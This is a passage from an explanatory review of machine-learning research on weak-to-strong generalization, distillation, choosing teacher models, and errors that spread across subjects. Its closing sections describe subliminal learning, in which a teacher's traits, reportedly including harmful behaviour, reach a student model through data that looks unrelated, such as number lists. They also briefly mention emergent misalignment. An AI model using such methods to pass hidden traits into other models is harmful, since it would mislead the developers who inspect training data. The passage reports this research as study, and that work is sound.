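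The method also needs a safeguard, because a student trained on its own answers could drift into saying "yes" to everything. Burns and colleagues prevented this by setting the cut-off between "yes" and "no" so that exactly half of each batch counted as "yes". This requires knowing roughly how common each answer is, and it is practical only for tasks with few possible answers. The method also did not overcome easy copying, with an average PGR of only about 5% when the questions contained the teacher's verdict.

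### Which part of an error the student keeps

*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) offers a mathematical explanation for tasks where the answer is a number. The student has a fixed set of features from pretraining, and fine-tuning only chooses how to combine them. Let Y be the true answer, T the teacher's prediction and S the student's. Fine-tuning picks the combination that minimizes the average squared distance between S and T, which the paper calls the misfit.

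The teacher's error on any example has two parts:

T − Y = (T − S) + (S − Y)

Squaring both sides and averaging over all examples gives

avg (T − Y)² = avg (T − S)² + avg (S − Y)² + 2 · avg [(T − S)(S − Y)]

Suppose that the student can use any weighted sum of its features and that one of these sums gives the true answer. Then the last term is zero. Since both S and Y are available to the student, so is S + t(S − Y) for any number t. If the last term were positive or negative, a small step in one direction or the other would bring the student closer to T. But S is already the closest available prediction, so no such step exists. What remains is the misfit identity:

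teacher's squared error = misfit + student's squared error

This is Pythagoras' theorem applied to predictions. The student is the point in its own space nearest to the teacher, so the line from teacher to student meets that space at a right angle.

Suppose a teacher marks essays and makes two systematic errors. It gives 2 points too many to long essays and 2 too few to short ones. It also gives 1 point too many to formal essays and 1 too few to informal ones. If half the essays are long and half are formal, independently of each other, its total errors are +3, +1, −1 and −3 equally often. The average squared error is (9 + 1 + 1 + 9)/4 = 5. Length contributes 4 of this and formality contributes 1.

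A student whose features capture formality but not length can copy only the formality error. Its misfit is 4 and its own error is 1. If its features capture length but not formality, its misfit is 1 and its own error is 4. The teacher's labels are equally inaccurate in both cases, but the first student removes most of the error and the second removes little. With enough data, random errors also become part of the misfit, because no feature predicts them.

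Charikar and colleagues prove a more general theorem. It requires only that the student's options form a convex set, meaning that any average of two available predictions is also available. The student can then always step from S towards Y, but may be unable to step away from Y. The last term can therefore be positive but not negative, so the student's error is lower than the teacher's by at least the misfit.

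In their experiments with artificial data, the gain was almost exactly equal to the misfit. They also trained students on labels from much smaller models to predict properties of molecules. On one of these datasets, the students' errors were between 1.07 and 1.24, which was 0.04 to 0.17 higher than if the gain had equaled the misfit, presumably because the students' features could not express the true answer exactly.

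The assumption that the student has the better features is crucial. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the roles, so that the model with the better features was the teacher, the misfit matched the student's loss of accuracy. A large misfit can therefore mean that the student has dropped the teacher's errors or that it has failed to learn the teacher's correct answers. Knowing that the student is the larger model does not settle which, because a larger model can have worse features. In one test with little pretraining data, the deeper of two networks learned the worse features, so the shallower one was in effect the stronger model.

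The language tasks in Burns and colleagues' work involve choosing between answers, and squared error is not the usual penalty for such tasks. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the result to a family of penalties that includes the −log p penalty used in classification. When the set of models the student can learn is not convex, they analyse weighted averages of several student models. This adds an error term that shrinks as the number of models grows.

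### Correction by similar examples

A student may also avoid copying an error because doing so would mean getting similar examples wrong. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, call this pseudo-label correction. A pseudo-label is a label supplied by a model or a simple rule. In their example, the rule labels a film review positive if it contains "incredible" more often than "horrible", and negative if it contains "horrible" more often.

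The rule wrongly labels "an incredible waste of time" as positive. A student that only counts words can copy this error by giving weight to the same two words as the rule. A student whose features represent meaning will treat the phrase almost like "a horrible waste of time", which the rule labels correctly, so it could copy the error only by giving different answers to two inputs it represents almost identically.

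Lang and colleagues turn this idea into a bound on the student's error. Let α now stand for the share of examples that the teacher mislabels, within one class such as negative reviews. A number c describes how closely the mislabelled examples are connected to correctly labelled ones. If c is 0.9 and the student is right on 80% of the correctly labelled examples, then more than 72% of the mislabelled examples have a neighbour among those 80%. For a student that always gives neighbours the same answer, the bound is

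student's error ≤ disagreement with teacher + α · (1 − 1.5c)

Without using the neighbours, the best general bound on the student's error is the disagreement plus α. If the teacher mislabels 20% of examples, the student disagrees with it on 20% and c is 0.9, the general bound is 40% but the new bound is 13%, which guarantees that the student is more accurate than its teacher. The new bound applies only if the disagreement is below a limit, which is about 34% in this example. A version for students that only usually treat neighbours alike needs a stricter definition of c.

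They tested the argument on reviews from the film site IMDb. The rule mislabelled 11% of the negative reviews it covered, and the student's error on them was 4% in the worst of five runs. On positive reviews the rule mislabelled 33%, and the student did no better, with a worst error of 35%. The estimated value of c was 0.85 for negative reviews and 0.50 for positive ones, so the student corrected the rule's mistakes where the connection was closer. But two classes from one dataset are little evidence, and the estimates of c are approximate.

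This correction fails if a teacher mislabels every example of a certain kind, as the misled annotator did with trick questions. The closest neighbours then all have the same wrong label, so answering them alike spreads the error instead of removing it.

### Capacity, regularization, training time and data

Neither argument explains why larger students copied less. A large network whose weights can all change should be able to express almost any error, including its teacher's. Theories from 2025 give different reasons why it might not, based on different assumptions.

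A stronger student may copy only some of its teacher's mistakes because it needs fewer features for the task. In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) assume that both models can express the right answer and that the teacher errs because it learned from a limited number of noisy gold labels. The student's features represent the task more compactly, so it picks up only the part of the teacher's error that lies in features they share. The student drops more of the error when the two models' features overlap less. This theory treats fine-tuning as a linear problem, which is reasonable only if fine-tuning changes the network little.

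The student's features may also extend weakly in many other directions, which can let it fit the teacher's errors. Liu and colleagues note that the student then needs early stopping or explicit regularization, such as a penalty on large weights. Moniri and Hassani's theory, in which the student learns easy features from its teacher and has the hard ones from pretraining, also relies on regularization. But in preliminary tests, Burns and colleagues found no significant improvement from stronger weight penalties or other ways of restricting the student. Stopping training at the best moment could have raised PGR by 15 points, which suggests that the length of training mattered more in their experiments.

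*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) shows how timing can matter in a small neural network. Each artificial image contains an easy signal, a hard signal or both, along with random noise. The teacher is a linear model that can use only the easy signal, so it guesses at random on images that contain only the hard signal. The student is a two-layer network that could in principle classify every image correctly. It starts from random weights, so its advantage comes from its design, not pretraining.

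The student can correct the teacher's mistakes because some images contain both signals. The teacher labels these images correctly because of the easy signal, and the student can learn from them what the hard signal means. It can then classify images that contain only the hard signal, about half of which the teacher mislabels. Oh and colleagues prove that when data are abundant, the student reaches almost zero test error early in training, while it still disagrees with many of the training labels. In their experiments, the student's test error rose back to nearly the teacher's when training continued until the student fit every label, but they did not prove this result.

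When data are scarce, the student memorises noise from the start. It still learns the signals well enough to classify new images if the dataset is above a certain size, but it performs poorly below that size. These results hold only if enough images contain both signals.

Other theories simplify more. Oh and colleagues describe a linear model by Wu and Sahai in which both teacher and student fit their labels exactly. Depending on the conditions, the student either generalizes well or does no better than guessing. Medvedev and colleagues compare a narrow network with a wider one, but only the final layer of each learns, and their theory relies on early stopping.

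The effect of more pseudo-labelled data depends on whether the student can reproduce the teacher's systematic errors. If it can, more data teaches it those errors more precisely; otherwise, more data only reduces the random variation in what it learns. This is why the theories also seem to disagree about whether more data helps. Burns and colleagues argue that with unlimited data, a student that simply fits the weak labels should copy its teacher perfectly, for a PGR of zero, whereas in the theory of Liu and colleagues, more pseudo-labels reduce the student's error.

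### When the teacher and the student see different data

A student can also fail to correct its teacher's mistakes because the teacher learned from a different mix of examples than the one it labels. Liu and colleagues study spurious correlations, patterns that hold in most of the data but have nothing to do with the right answer. For example, most photographs of cows show pastures and most photographs of camels show deserts, so a model may learn to recognise the background instead of the animal. The exceptions, such as cows in a desert, are the minority group.

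According to the theory, a student can improve on its teacher even when the same spurious correlation affects both the teacher's gold data and the examples the teacher labels. If the minority share is the same in both sets, the student always improves on its teacher, given enough pseudo-labels. If the shares differ, it may do worse than the teacher however many pseudo-labels it gets.

The formulas are simple when the two models represent the groups in unrelated ways and pseudo-labels are plentiful. Apart from a common factor, the expected squared errors are

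teacher: p + (t − g)² · M

student: 1 + (u − g)² · M

Here g, u and t are the minority shares in the teacher's gold data, the pseudo-labelled data and the test data. M measures how far apart the groups are. p is at least 2 and grows with the number of features the teacher uses to represent the groups. The table uses p = 3, M = 50, a minority share of 40% in the gold data and a balanced test set.

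| Minority share in the pseudo-labelled data | Teacher's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| 40% (same as the gold data) | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 3.5 | 1.5 |

This happens for the same reason that a line fitted to scattered points is less precise further from the average of the data. The teacher's errors roughly balance out over a mix of groups like the one it was trained on. Over a different mix, they leave a remainder that resembles a real pattern in the task, and the student copies it because it can represent that pattern. Even a perfectly balanced set is slightly worse here than one with the same imbalance as the teacher's training data.

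Liu and colleagues found the same tendency in four image datasets, training only the final classifier of pretrained models. The minority share in the original training sets was between 0% and 5%. When they used that share for both teacher and student, the student outperformed its teacher on all four datasets. The gain shrank as they made the student's data more balanced. When the teacher was trained on balanced data, the gain instead grew with the minority share in the student's data. A student can outperform its teacher and still rely heavily on the background.

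They also propose a remedy that doesn't require knowing which group an example belongs to. After ordinary training, the student trains again on the pseudo-labelled examples where it is most confident, with a different penalty:

(1 − p^q) / q

where p is again the probability that the student gives to the label, and q is a setting between 0 and 1. The usual −log p penalty gives the strongest push to improbable labels. With q at 0.7, for example, a label at a probability of 0.01 gets less than half as strong a push as one at 0.9. Labels that sharply contradict the student therefore have much less influence.

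The remedy raised average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. The mean relative improvement ranged from 4% to 12% across the four datasets. When the teacher's data were imbalanced and the student's were balanced, part of the benefit unexpectedly came from having fewer minority-group examples among the confident ones, which brought the student's data closer to the teacher's mix.

It is unclear whether this would work for language models. Burns and colleagues had tried the same penalty without selecting confident examples and found it no better than the usual one. Selecting the labels the teacher was most confident about helped only when the labels were very poor, around 60% accurate, and not when they were 70% to 80% accurate.

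## Does a better teacher always make a better student?

Outside weak-to-strong experiments, developers usually choose the most capable teacher they can afford because they expect it to make fewer mistakes. This often works, but a student can do worse under a very strong teacher than under a moderately strong one, a problem researchers call the capacity gap.

### The capacity gap

In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained language models with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text, using some as teachers for others. At each position in a document, the teacher gave a probability to every token that could come next. The student learned to match these probabilities and never trained on the token that actually came next. The researchers measured each model by its loss, which is the average of −log p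 over new text, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A lower loss means better predictions.

The students improved as their teachers did up to a point, after which the students' loss began to rise. The distance between the teacher's probabilities and the student's grew with every improvement in the teacher, meaning that the student imitated it less closely.

How much a teacher helped also depended on the student. In one set of runs, a student with 198 million parameters did better with any of the teachers than when trained directly on text. A student with 1.82 billion parameters did better with a teacher only when that teacher came from the group trained with the most computation.

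An earlier paper, *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023), proposed that the best teacher size can be calculated from the student's size. Busbridge and colleagues found that a teacher's size affects the student only through the teacher's loss, so a small teacher trained on a lot of text and a large one trained on little produce equally good students if their losses are the same. Busbridge and colleagues treat the earlier rule as a special case that holds when every teacher has trained on the most efficient amount of text for its size.

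### Why a stronger teacher can be less useful

Busbridge and colleagues prove that a capacity gap arises in a simple mathematical model. The correct function is a weighted sum of components, and the teacher and student can each use only some of them. A limit on the sum of each one's squared weights represents its limited capacity.

Suppose the correct function has four components, each with a weight of 1, and the squared weights of any model can add up to at most 1. The student can use only the first component. A weak teacher that also uses only the first component gives it a weight of 1. The teacher misses the other three components, so its squared error is 3. The student copies the teacher exactly, so its squared error is also 3.

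A stronger teacher uses all four components, but the limit forces it to give each a weight of 0.5. Its squared error is 4 × 0.5² = 1, a third of the weak teacher's. The student can copy only the weight of 0.5 on the first component, so its error is 0.25 + 3 = 3.25. The better teacher produces a worse student because spreading its weight across all four components makes it less accurate on the only one the student can learn.

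The researchers found the same pattern in small neural networks trained on an artificial puzzle with easy and hard cases. As they made the teacher larger, a student of intermediate size improved and then got worse. The same happened when they gave a teacher of fixed size more training data, so the cause was how completely the teacher had learned the puzzle. They expect the principle to carry over to large networks, but the proof covers only the simple model.

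### A formula for the student's loss

Busbridge and colleagues fitted a formula to 697 distillation runs with language models. It has two parts:

student's loss = teacher's loss + imitation penalty

With the fitted constants rounded, the imitation penalty is

(1/L_T^2.55) · [1 + (L_T/(1.315·L₀))^11.1]^(−47) · (2,243/N^0.321 + 24,181/D^0.637)^0.764

L_T is the teacher's loss, and L₀ is the loss the student would have reached by training directly on the same amount of text. N is the number of parameters in the student, and D is the number of tokens it trains on.

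If the teacher's loss is well above L₀, the penalty is almost zero and the student's loss ends up about the same as the teacher's. As the teacher improves, the penalty grows, but at first it grows more slowly than the teacher's loss falls, so the student benefits. The capacity gap begins when the penalty grows faster than the loss falls.

The table shows the formula's results for two students trained on 512 billion tokens. All the values lie within the range of sizes and data that the experiments covered.

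| Teacher's loss | Loss of student with 198 million parameters | Loss of student with 1.82 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 2.46 | 2.40 |
| 2.2 | 2.42 | 2.21 |
| 2.0 | 2.45 | 2.08 |
| 1.9 | 2.47 | 2.07 |
| No teacher (direct training on text) | 2.44 | 2.08 |

For the small student, the best teacher in the table has a loss of 2.2. Switching to a teacher with a loss of 1.9 lowers the teacher's loss by 0.30 but raises the imitation penalty from 0.22 to 0.57, so the student's loss rises by 0.05. The student then typically gives the correct next token a probability about 5% lower, and it would have done better without a teacher. The larger student improves with each better teacher in the table.

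The predicted harm is modest. The formula's predictions are usually within about 1% of the measured loss, or roughly 0.02, so a difference of 0.05 is not far above its margin of error. Busbridge and colleagues also chose a formula that allows for a capacity gap, so its shape is not separate evidence that the gap exists. The rise in loss they measured directly is stronger evidence.

With a teacher whose loss is 2.4, the larger student only gets down to 2.40, although it could reach 2.08 on its own. This fits the results for students larger than their teachers. With a moderate amount of data, the student's loss fell below the teacher's, which is called weak-to-strong generalization. With much more data, the student's loss rose again until it matched the teacher's.

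In the table, even the best teacher hardly improves on direct training, because 512 billion tokens is a lot of text for models this small. Busbridge and colleagues conclude that distillation can't outperform direct training once the student has enough data and computation. Distillation is more efficient when these are limited and a teacher already exists. If developers would have to train a teacher just for one student, training the student directly is the better choice.

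These results come from one collection of English web text, and most of the models scored close to chance on harder tests of mathematics and general knowledge. The students were trained on all of the teacher's probabilities, whereas many developers train students on text written by the teacher. Busbridge and colleagues expect their broader findings to apply to that method but did not test this.

### Comparing teachers of reasoning

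Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) tested teachers that write out worked solutions in *Open Thoughts*. They ran more than 1,000 experiments to find the best way to build training data for mathematics, programming and science. In a typical experiment, they produced 31,600 questions with solutions, used them to fine-tune the same 7-billion-parameter student (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct), and averaged its scores on eight tests.

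One study compared DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and Phi-4-reasoning-plus as teachers. DeepSeek-R1 was a common choice of teacher, and it outscored QwQ-32B by 9% on a programming test and by 8% and 23% on two science tests. But QwQ-32B produced better students on average.

| Teacher | Student's average after programming questions | Student's average after mathematics questions |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 44.2 | 44.2 |
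| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.3 | 41.6 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 29.0 | 30.6 |

The experiment doesn't establish whether this is another capacity gap, because the teachers differ in style and solution length as well as in ability. QwQ-32B also belongs to the same Qwen family as the student, which may have made its solutions easier to imitate. Guha and colleagues would have needed students from several families and of several sizes to separate these explanations.

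The choice of questions mattered even more. When DeepSeek-R1 wrote all the solutions, students trained on the best and worst of 27 sources of programming questions differed by 17.2 points in average score. Guha and colleagues then tested whether a mixture would be better than a single source. Each time, they drew 31,600 questions, split equally among the top one, two, four, eight or sixteen sources.

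| Programming sources in the mixture | Student's average score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 39.9 |
| 2 | 41.3 |
| 4 | 38.6 |
| 8 | 37.0 |
| 16 | 36.4 |

One or two sources were also best for mathematics and science. Guha and colleagues conclude that source quality matters more than diversity. However, each larger mixture added lower-ranked sources, so the test can't show how well a mixture of sixteen equally good sources would work. One teacher answered all the questions, so the drop in performance doesn't come from mixing accurate teachers with inaccurate ones.

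A source can therefore lower a student's score even if it doesn't contain more wrong answers. When the total number of questions is fixed, each question from a poor source takes the place of one from a better source, which is a separate problem from contamination.

Guha and colleagues used their findings to build a set of 1.2 million examples with QwQ-32B as the teacher. A 7-billion-parameter student trained on it scored 53% on a 2025 mathematics contest. DeepSeek's student of the same size, taught by DeepSeek-R1, scored 38%. The two projects differed in many ways, so the choice of teacher explains at most part of the gain.

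### Many solutions from a weaker model

A weaker teacher also needs less computation to run. In *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better*, Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) compared a weaker teacher, Gemma2-9B, with a stronger one, Gemma2-27B, using the same amount of computation for each. The models have 9 billion and 27 billion parameters, and the computation needed to generate a token is roughly proportional to a model's parameter count, so the weaker teacher could generate three solutions for every one from the stronger teacher. The researchers then discarded all solutions whose final answer did not match the gold answer.

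They compared the remaining data on three measures. Coverage is the share of problems with at least one correct solution, and diversity is the average number of different correct solutions per problem. The false-positive rate is the share of the remaining solutions that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning.

Suppose the stronger teacher solves a certain kind of problem 40% of the time and the weaker one 25%. One attempt per problem by the stronger teacher gives 40% coverage, while three independent attempts by the weaker one give 1 − 0.75³ = 58%. The weaker teacher also produces more correct solutions, on average 0.75 per problem compared with 0.4.

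The real data followed this pattern. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, three attempts by the weaker model gave 11% higher coverage and 86% higher diversity than one attempt by the stronger model. With 30 attempts against 10, coverage was 6% higher and diversity 125% higher. The weaker model's false-positive rate was also 7% higher, according to human ratings of 50 solutions from each model.

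Bansal and colleagues trained three students on each kind of data. They also compared two commercial models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro, using prices instead of computation. Flash could write 35 solutions for the price of one from Pro. The table shows how much more accurate students were on MATH when trained on the weaker model's data than when trained on the stronger model's.

| Student | Gemma2, 3 solutions against 1 | Gemma2, 30 against 10 | Gemini 1.5, 35 against 1 | Gemini 1.5, 5 against 1 |
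|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 6% | 5.8% | 31.6% | 19.1% |
| Gemma2-9B | 3.8% | 2% | 14.4% | 9.8% |
| Gemma2-27B | 5.8% | 4.3% | 10.9% | 5.7% |

In the last row of the Gemma2 columns, the stronger model learned more from the weaker model's solutions than from its own. The last column is notable because five solutions from Flash cost about 15% as much as one from Pro.

These gains depended on the number of solutions. When both Gemma2 models wrote one solution per problem, the stronger model's data produced better students. Tests with reduced versions of the weaker model's data showed that both coverage and diversity contributed to the gains. Results for programming were less consistent. These models are now old, but the same calculation applies to current models, and the result would depend on their prices and abilities.

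For two of the three students, splitting the budget evenly between the two Gemma2 models did worse than using only one of them. Bansal and colleagues suggest that solutions in two different styles may be harder to learn from. The mixed data also had slightly lower coverage than the weaker model's data alone, at 68.8% against 70.7%.

The weaker teacher was competitive because filtering against the gold answers, a reliable source, removed most of its mistakes before training. In the invented example, 75% of the weaker teacher's solutions are wrong before filtering, compared with 60% of the stronger teacher's. Without a filter, the student would train on all of these wrong solutions.

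Bansal and colleagues also tested training without gold answers to check the solutions against. When they kept every solution, the stronger Gemma2 model's data became slightly better than the weaker one's. Using a language model to filter the solutions cut the share of wrong ones from over 65% to about 25%, but the stronger model's data remained slightly better. With the Gemini models, whose unfiltered solutions were wrong 40% to 48% of the time, the cheaper model's data was still better. A weaker teacher can therefore be the better choice even without gold answers, if it isn't much less accurate than the stronger one.

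### What students learn from wrong solutions

In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, a model gained almost as much accuracy from solutions with wrong answers as from correct ones. Solutions with wrong answers can still consist mostly of correct steps. For example, a solution to 3 × 17 + 9 might correctly multiply 3 by 17 to get 51, then add 9 and get 61. The answer is wrong, but the student still gets a correct example of multiplying before adding. If these mistakes vary from problem to problem, they should behave like random errors, while the correct steps recur and reinforce each other.

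A teacher that always added before multiplying would be more harmful. It would calculate 17 + 9 = 26 and 3 × 26 = 78, and its student could learn the wrong order as a rule. If we only count wrong final answers, 61 and 78 are equally bad.

Guha and colleagues' results are consistent with students tolerating some wrong solutions, although the evidence is indirect. For each filter, they generated 63,200 solutions, applied the filter and trained on 31,600 of those that remained. In mathematics, students averaged 41.6 points when trained on randomly chosen solutions and 40.0 when trained on solutions that a GPT model had checked. No filter in any subject gave a clear enough gain to justify discarding data. But the checking model makes mistakes too, and it may have removed solutions to the hardest questions, which could be the most useful. Wrong solutions may therefore still do harm, even though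 these filters did not help.

However, in one comparison without filtering, Bansal and colleagues found that two of their three students did better with five Flash solutions per problem than with 35. They attribute this to the larger number of wrong solutions among the 35. But five solutions from the same model should contain about the same proportion of wrong ones, so the number alone may not explain the result.

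A correct final answer can come from faulty reasoning. The weaker teachers' filtered data had a higher rate of these false positives, so their students might have learned to reach right answers by faulty steps. Bansal and colleagues checked the students' reasoning with Gemini 1.5 Pro and found that these students had false-positive rates about as low as those of the stronger teachers' students. They apparently did not learn the faulty steps, although Gemini may have missed some errors.

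### What accuracy leaves out

When teachers supply probabilities, two equally accurate teachers can give a student very different information. Suppose 70% of messages with a certain wording are complaints. One teacher gives "complaint" a probability of 70% for these messages, and another gives it 99%. Both always choose "complaint", so they are equally accurate. But the average penalty, −log p, where p is the probability given to the correct label, is 0.61 for the first teacher and 1.39 for the second. A student that matches the second teacher will be far too confident.

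Morad, Shlezinger and Eldar (2026), in *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers*, analyse why accurate probabilities help. Suppose a student already gives "complaint" the correct probability of 0.7. With ordinary labels, seven messages in ten push its raw score for "complaint" up by 0.3, and three push it down by 0.7. These pushes cancel on average, but each one moves the weights away from their best values, whereas a teacher that gives exactly 0.7 causes no push.

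Morad and colleagues prove that training on the true probabilities removes this source of noise. As the teacher's probabilities become less accurate, the benefit shrinks and eventually disappears. Their experiments used Bayesian teachers, which account for uncertainty in their weights and usually give more realistic probabilities. Students of these teachers were up to 4.27% more accurate than students of ordinary teachers, and their training was up to 30% less noisy.

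The proof assumes that the student can represent the true probabilities. A student affected by the capacity gap can't do this, so the theory doesn't imply that the teacher with the most accurate probabilities is always best for a small student.

Busbridge and colleagues found that the form of the teacher's output also matters. Students that learned from all of the teacher's probabilities had realistic confidence, which improved with more training data, while those that learned only the teacher's most probable token were overconfident and got worse with more data. The teachers were the same in both cases, but reducing their probabilities to a single answer had created a systematic error that the teachers did not have.

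A teacher's accuracy is still useful to know because it affects how many of its solutions are correct, and better teachers usually help a student that has enough capacity to follow them. But the outcome also depends on the student, the budget, the form of the output and whether someone can check the answers. Developers can account for all of these by training trial students on a small sample from each candidate teacher, as Guha and colleagues did.

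Even then, the best teacher may differ from one subject to another. Training on QwQ-32B's mathematics solutions raised the student's average in mathematics to 71.6, compared with 64.8 for DeepSeek-R1's solutions. On programming tests, which neither set of solutions covered, the student trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions did better, scoring 14.9 against 10.9.

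## Do errors spread to subjects on which the faulty source said nothing?

Training on one subject can affect another, as the programming scores in Guha and colleagues' experiments suggest. Researchers have found two ways this can do harm. In subliminal learning, a student model acquires a teacher's trait from data that do not mention it. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on bad answers in one field gives harmful answers in others.

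### A preference passed on through numbers

Cloud and colleagues first described subliminal learning in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated their main experiment, which works as follows:

1. The researchers give a language model a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes every conversation, telling it that it loves cats. This model is the teacher.
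2. They ask the teacher thousands of times to continue a list of three-digit numbers.
3. A program discards every reply that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers, until 10,000 valid replies have accumulated.
4. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on these replies. The student never sees the instruction about cats.

The researchers then ask the student about its favourite animal in 50 different ways. If the experiment works, the student names cats much more often than the original model did.

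Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, which they trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. It was less consistent in models with public weights. In one, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the student picked up preferences only for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes. Traits could also pass through code and written reasoning, and harmful behaviour spread as well as preferences.

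Training on any list of numbers might change a model's favourite animal by accident. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) therefore includes a control student trained on numbers from a teacher with a neutral prompt. The internal changes in this student had a similarity of only about 0.1 to those that a trait prompt causes in a teacher, where 1 is a perfect match. The similarity rose steadily during training in students whose teachers had the trait.

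Traits usually pass from teacher to student only when both are copies of the same base model. However, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) report in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* that Draganov and colleagues found traits could pass between different models when the requests to the teacher covered a broad range of subjects.

### Why a shared starting point matters

The two-weight model from the first section shows how this can happen. It answers question 1 with a + b and question 2 with a. Suppose a teacher starts with a = 6 and b = 4 and is then trained to answer question 1 with 12 instead of the correct 10. Training raises both weights by 1, to a = 7 and b = 5, so the teacher's answer to question 2 changes from 6 to 7.

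A student with the original weights trains only on the teacher's answer to question 2. This raises a to 7 and the student's answer to question 1 from 10 to 11. The student has picked up half of the teacher's error on question 1, although that question was not in its training data.

A second student might answer question 2 with a but question 1 with b − a, starting with a = 6 and b = 16. Before training, it gives the same answers as the first student. After the same training, its answer to question 1 falls from 10 to 9, further from the teacher's 12. The teacher's error passes to the student only if the student's weights connect the two questions in the same way as the teacher's.

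Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, develop a general version of this argument. Teacher and student start from the same weights, θ₀. The teacher takes one small training step on some task:

d = −η_T·g

Here d is the change in the teacher's weights, g is the direction in which the task penalty rises fastest, and η_T is the step size. The student then learns to match the teacher's outputs on unrelated inputs. To a first approximation, the gap between their outputs is J·d, where the matrix J describes how much each output changes with each weight. The student's step to close this gap, with step size η, is

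s = η·Jᵀ·J·d

This step changes the student's penalty on the teacher's task by about

g·s = −(η/η_T)·‖J·d‖²

A squared length cannot be negative, so the penalty falls or stays the same. This holds for any task the teacher has learned, including giving wrong answers. If the two models start from different weights, the expression is no longer a squared length and can have either sign.

The guarantee covers only one small step, whereas real training takes many. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tested longer training on a small network for recognising handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned the digits using only the ten digit outputs. The student started from the teacher's initial weights and learned to match the teacher's three extra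 outputs on images of random noise.

The student never trained on a digit or a label, yet it recognised 55% of digits on average over 100 runs, compared with 10% for guessing. Its updates had an average similarity of only 0.0075 to those that would have taught it digits directly, but 78% of them pointed at least slightly in the same direction. When Kitkana and Arora removed the small component in that direction, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student still matched the three extra outputs just as well. A weak push in a consistent direction adds up over many examples, as a small systematic error in labels does.

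A remedy that keeps the student's outputs close to their original values early in training slowed the transfer, but accuracy still reached 49%.

### Low-rank fine-tuning and steering vectors

It is less clear why subliminal learning happens in large language models, and two explanations from 2026 seem at first to compete. Nief and colleagues attribute it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap method of fine-tuning. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix, W₀, and adds a correction made from two thin matrices:

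W = W₀ + (α/r)·B·A

Here r is the rank, and α controls the size of the correction. A W₀ with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns contains 16 million weights. At rank 8, B and A together contain only 64,000, and the correction can change the layer's output in at most eight independent directions.

Nief and colleagues found that the effect was usually strongest in students trained at an intermediate rank, and that it disappeared when training could change all the weights. With Qwen's default system prompt, students of a teacher that favored wolves named wolves in 1% of answers at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512, compared with 9% for the original model. The effect was strongest at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles, and did not appear at any rank for dolphins. Cloud and colleagues had used only rank 8 for open models, which helps explain why they found the effect for so few animals.

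The effect also depended on the system prompt. Rank-8 students trained with a prompt that called them ChatGPT named wolves in 97.9% of answers under that prompt, but only 0.9% under Qwen's default prompt. In students trained with the default prompt, applying the LoRA correction only at the word "Qwen" reproduced most of the preference for cats or eagles. These students had learned to express the preference after particular opening words.

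Blank and colleagues instead describe what the student learns. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to the activations to change the model's behaviour. Blank and colleagues calculated one vector from the average change that the trait prompt caused in the teacher's activations, and another from the average change that fine-tuning caused in the student's. The two vectors pointed in similar directions.

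They then tested whether these vectors caused the effect. Removing the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers prevented almost all of the transfer, even though the trait prompt was still there. Adding the vector without the prompt produced numbers that passed on the trait. In the student, undoing the change along its own vector removed more than half of the trait behaviour, so the vector explains much but not all of the effect.

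This account also helps explain why only some traits transfer. Across 16 animals, students generally acquired the preferences that a steering vector could produce in the original model. Steering had no effect for four animals, and none of those preferences transferred. A vector's influence on number sequences is specific to the model, so another model is unlikely to learn the trait from those sequences.

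The two explanations are largely compatible, because Nief and colleagues study when the effect occurs and Blank and colleagues study what the student learns. Both found no transfer of preferences when all the weights were adjustable. Nief and colleagues also found that, at ranks below 64, the strongest single direction in the LoRA correction reproduced most of the effect, as one would expect if the student had learned a steering vector. However, Blank and colleagues report subliminal learning in Llama 3.1, and Nief and colleagues did not find it there.

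The effect is probably not just an artifact of LoRA, however. It appeared in the digit network without LoRA. Hu and colleagues also produced it in language models by training only the embedding matrix, which converts tokens into numbers, including in models where standard LoRA training had failed to produce it. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the strongest results from Cloud and colleagues remain unexplained. The training method seems to determine whether a student picks up a signal already in the data.

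### Related traits and images

A student may also acquire a trait different from its teacher's. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) measured how training on one teacher's data changed the probability of each of 30 answers, such as colours. Data from a teacher that preferred emerald could raise the probability of "green" more than that of "emerald".

In 75% of 900 evaluations, at least one other answer gained more than the teacher's own trait. The teacher's trait came first in the other 25%, compared with about 3% expected by chance among 30 answers, which suggests that the transfer was not mostly random. Gains were also larger among related answers than unrelated ones in all 30 experimental settings. A developer who tests a student only for the teacher's known trait could therefore miss a larger change in a related one.

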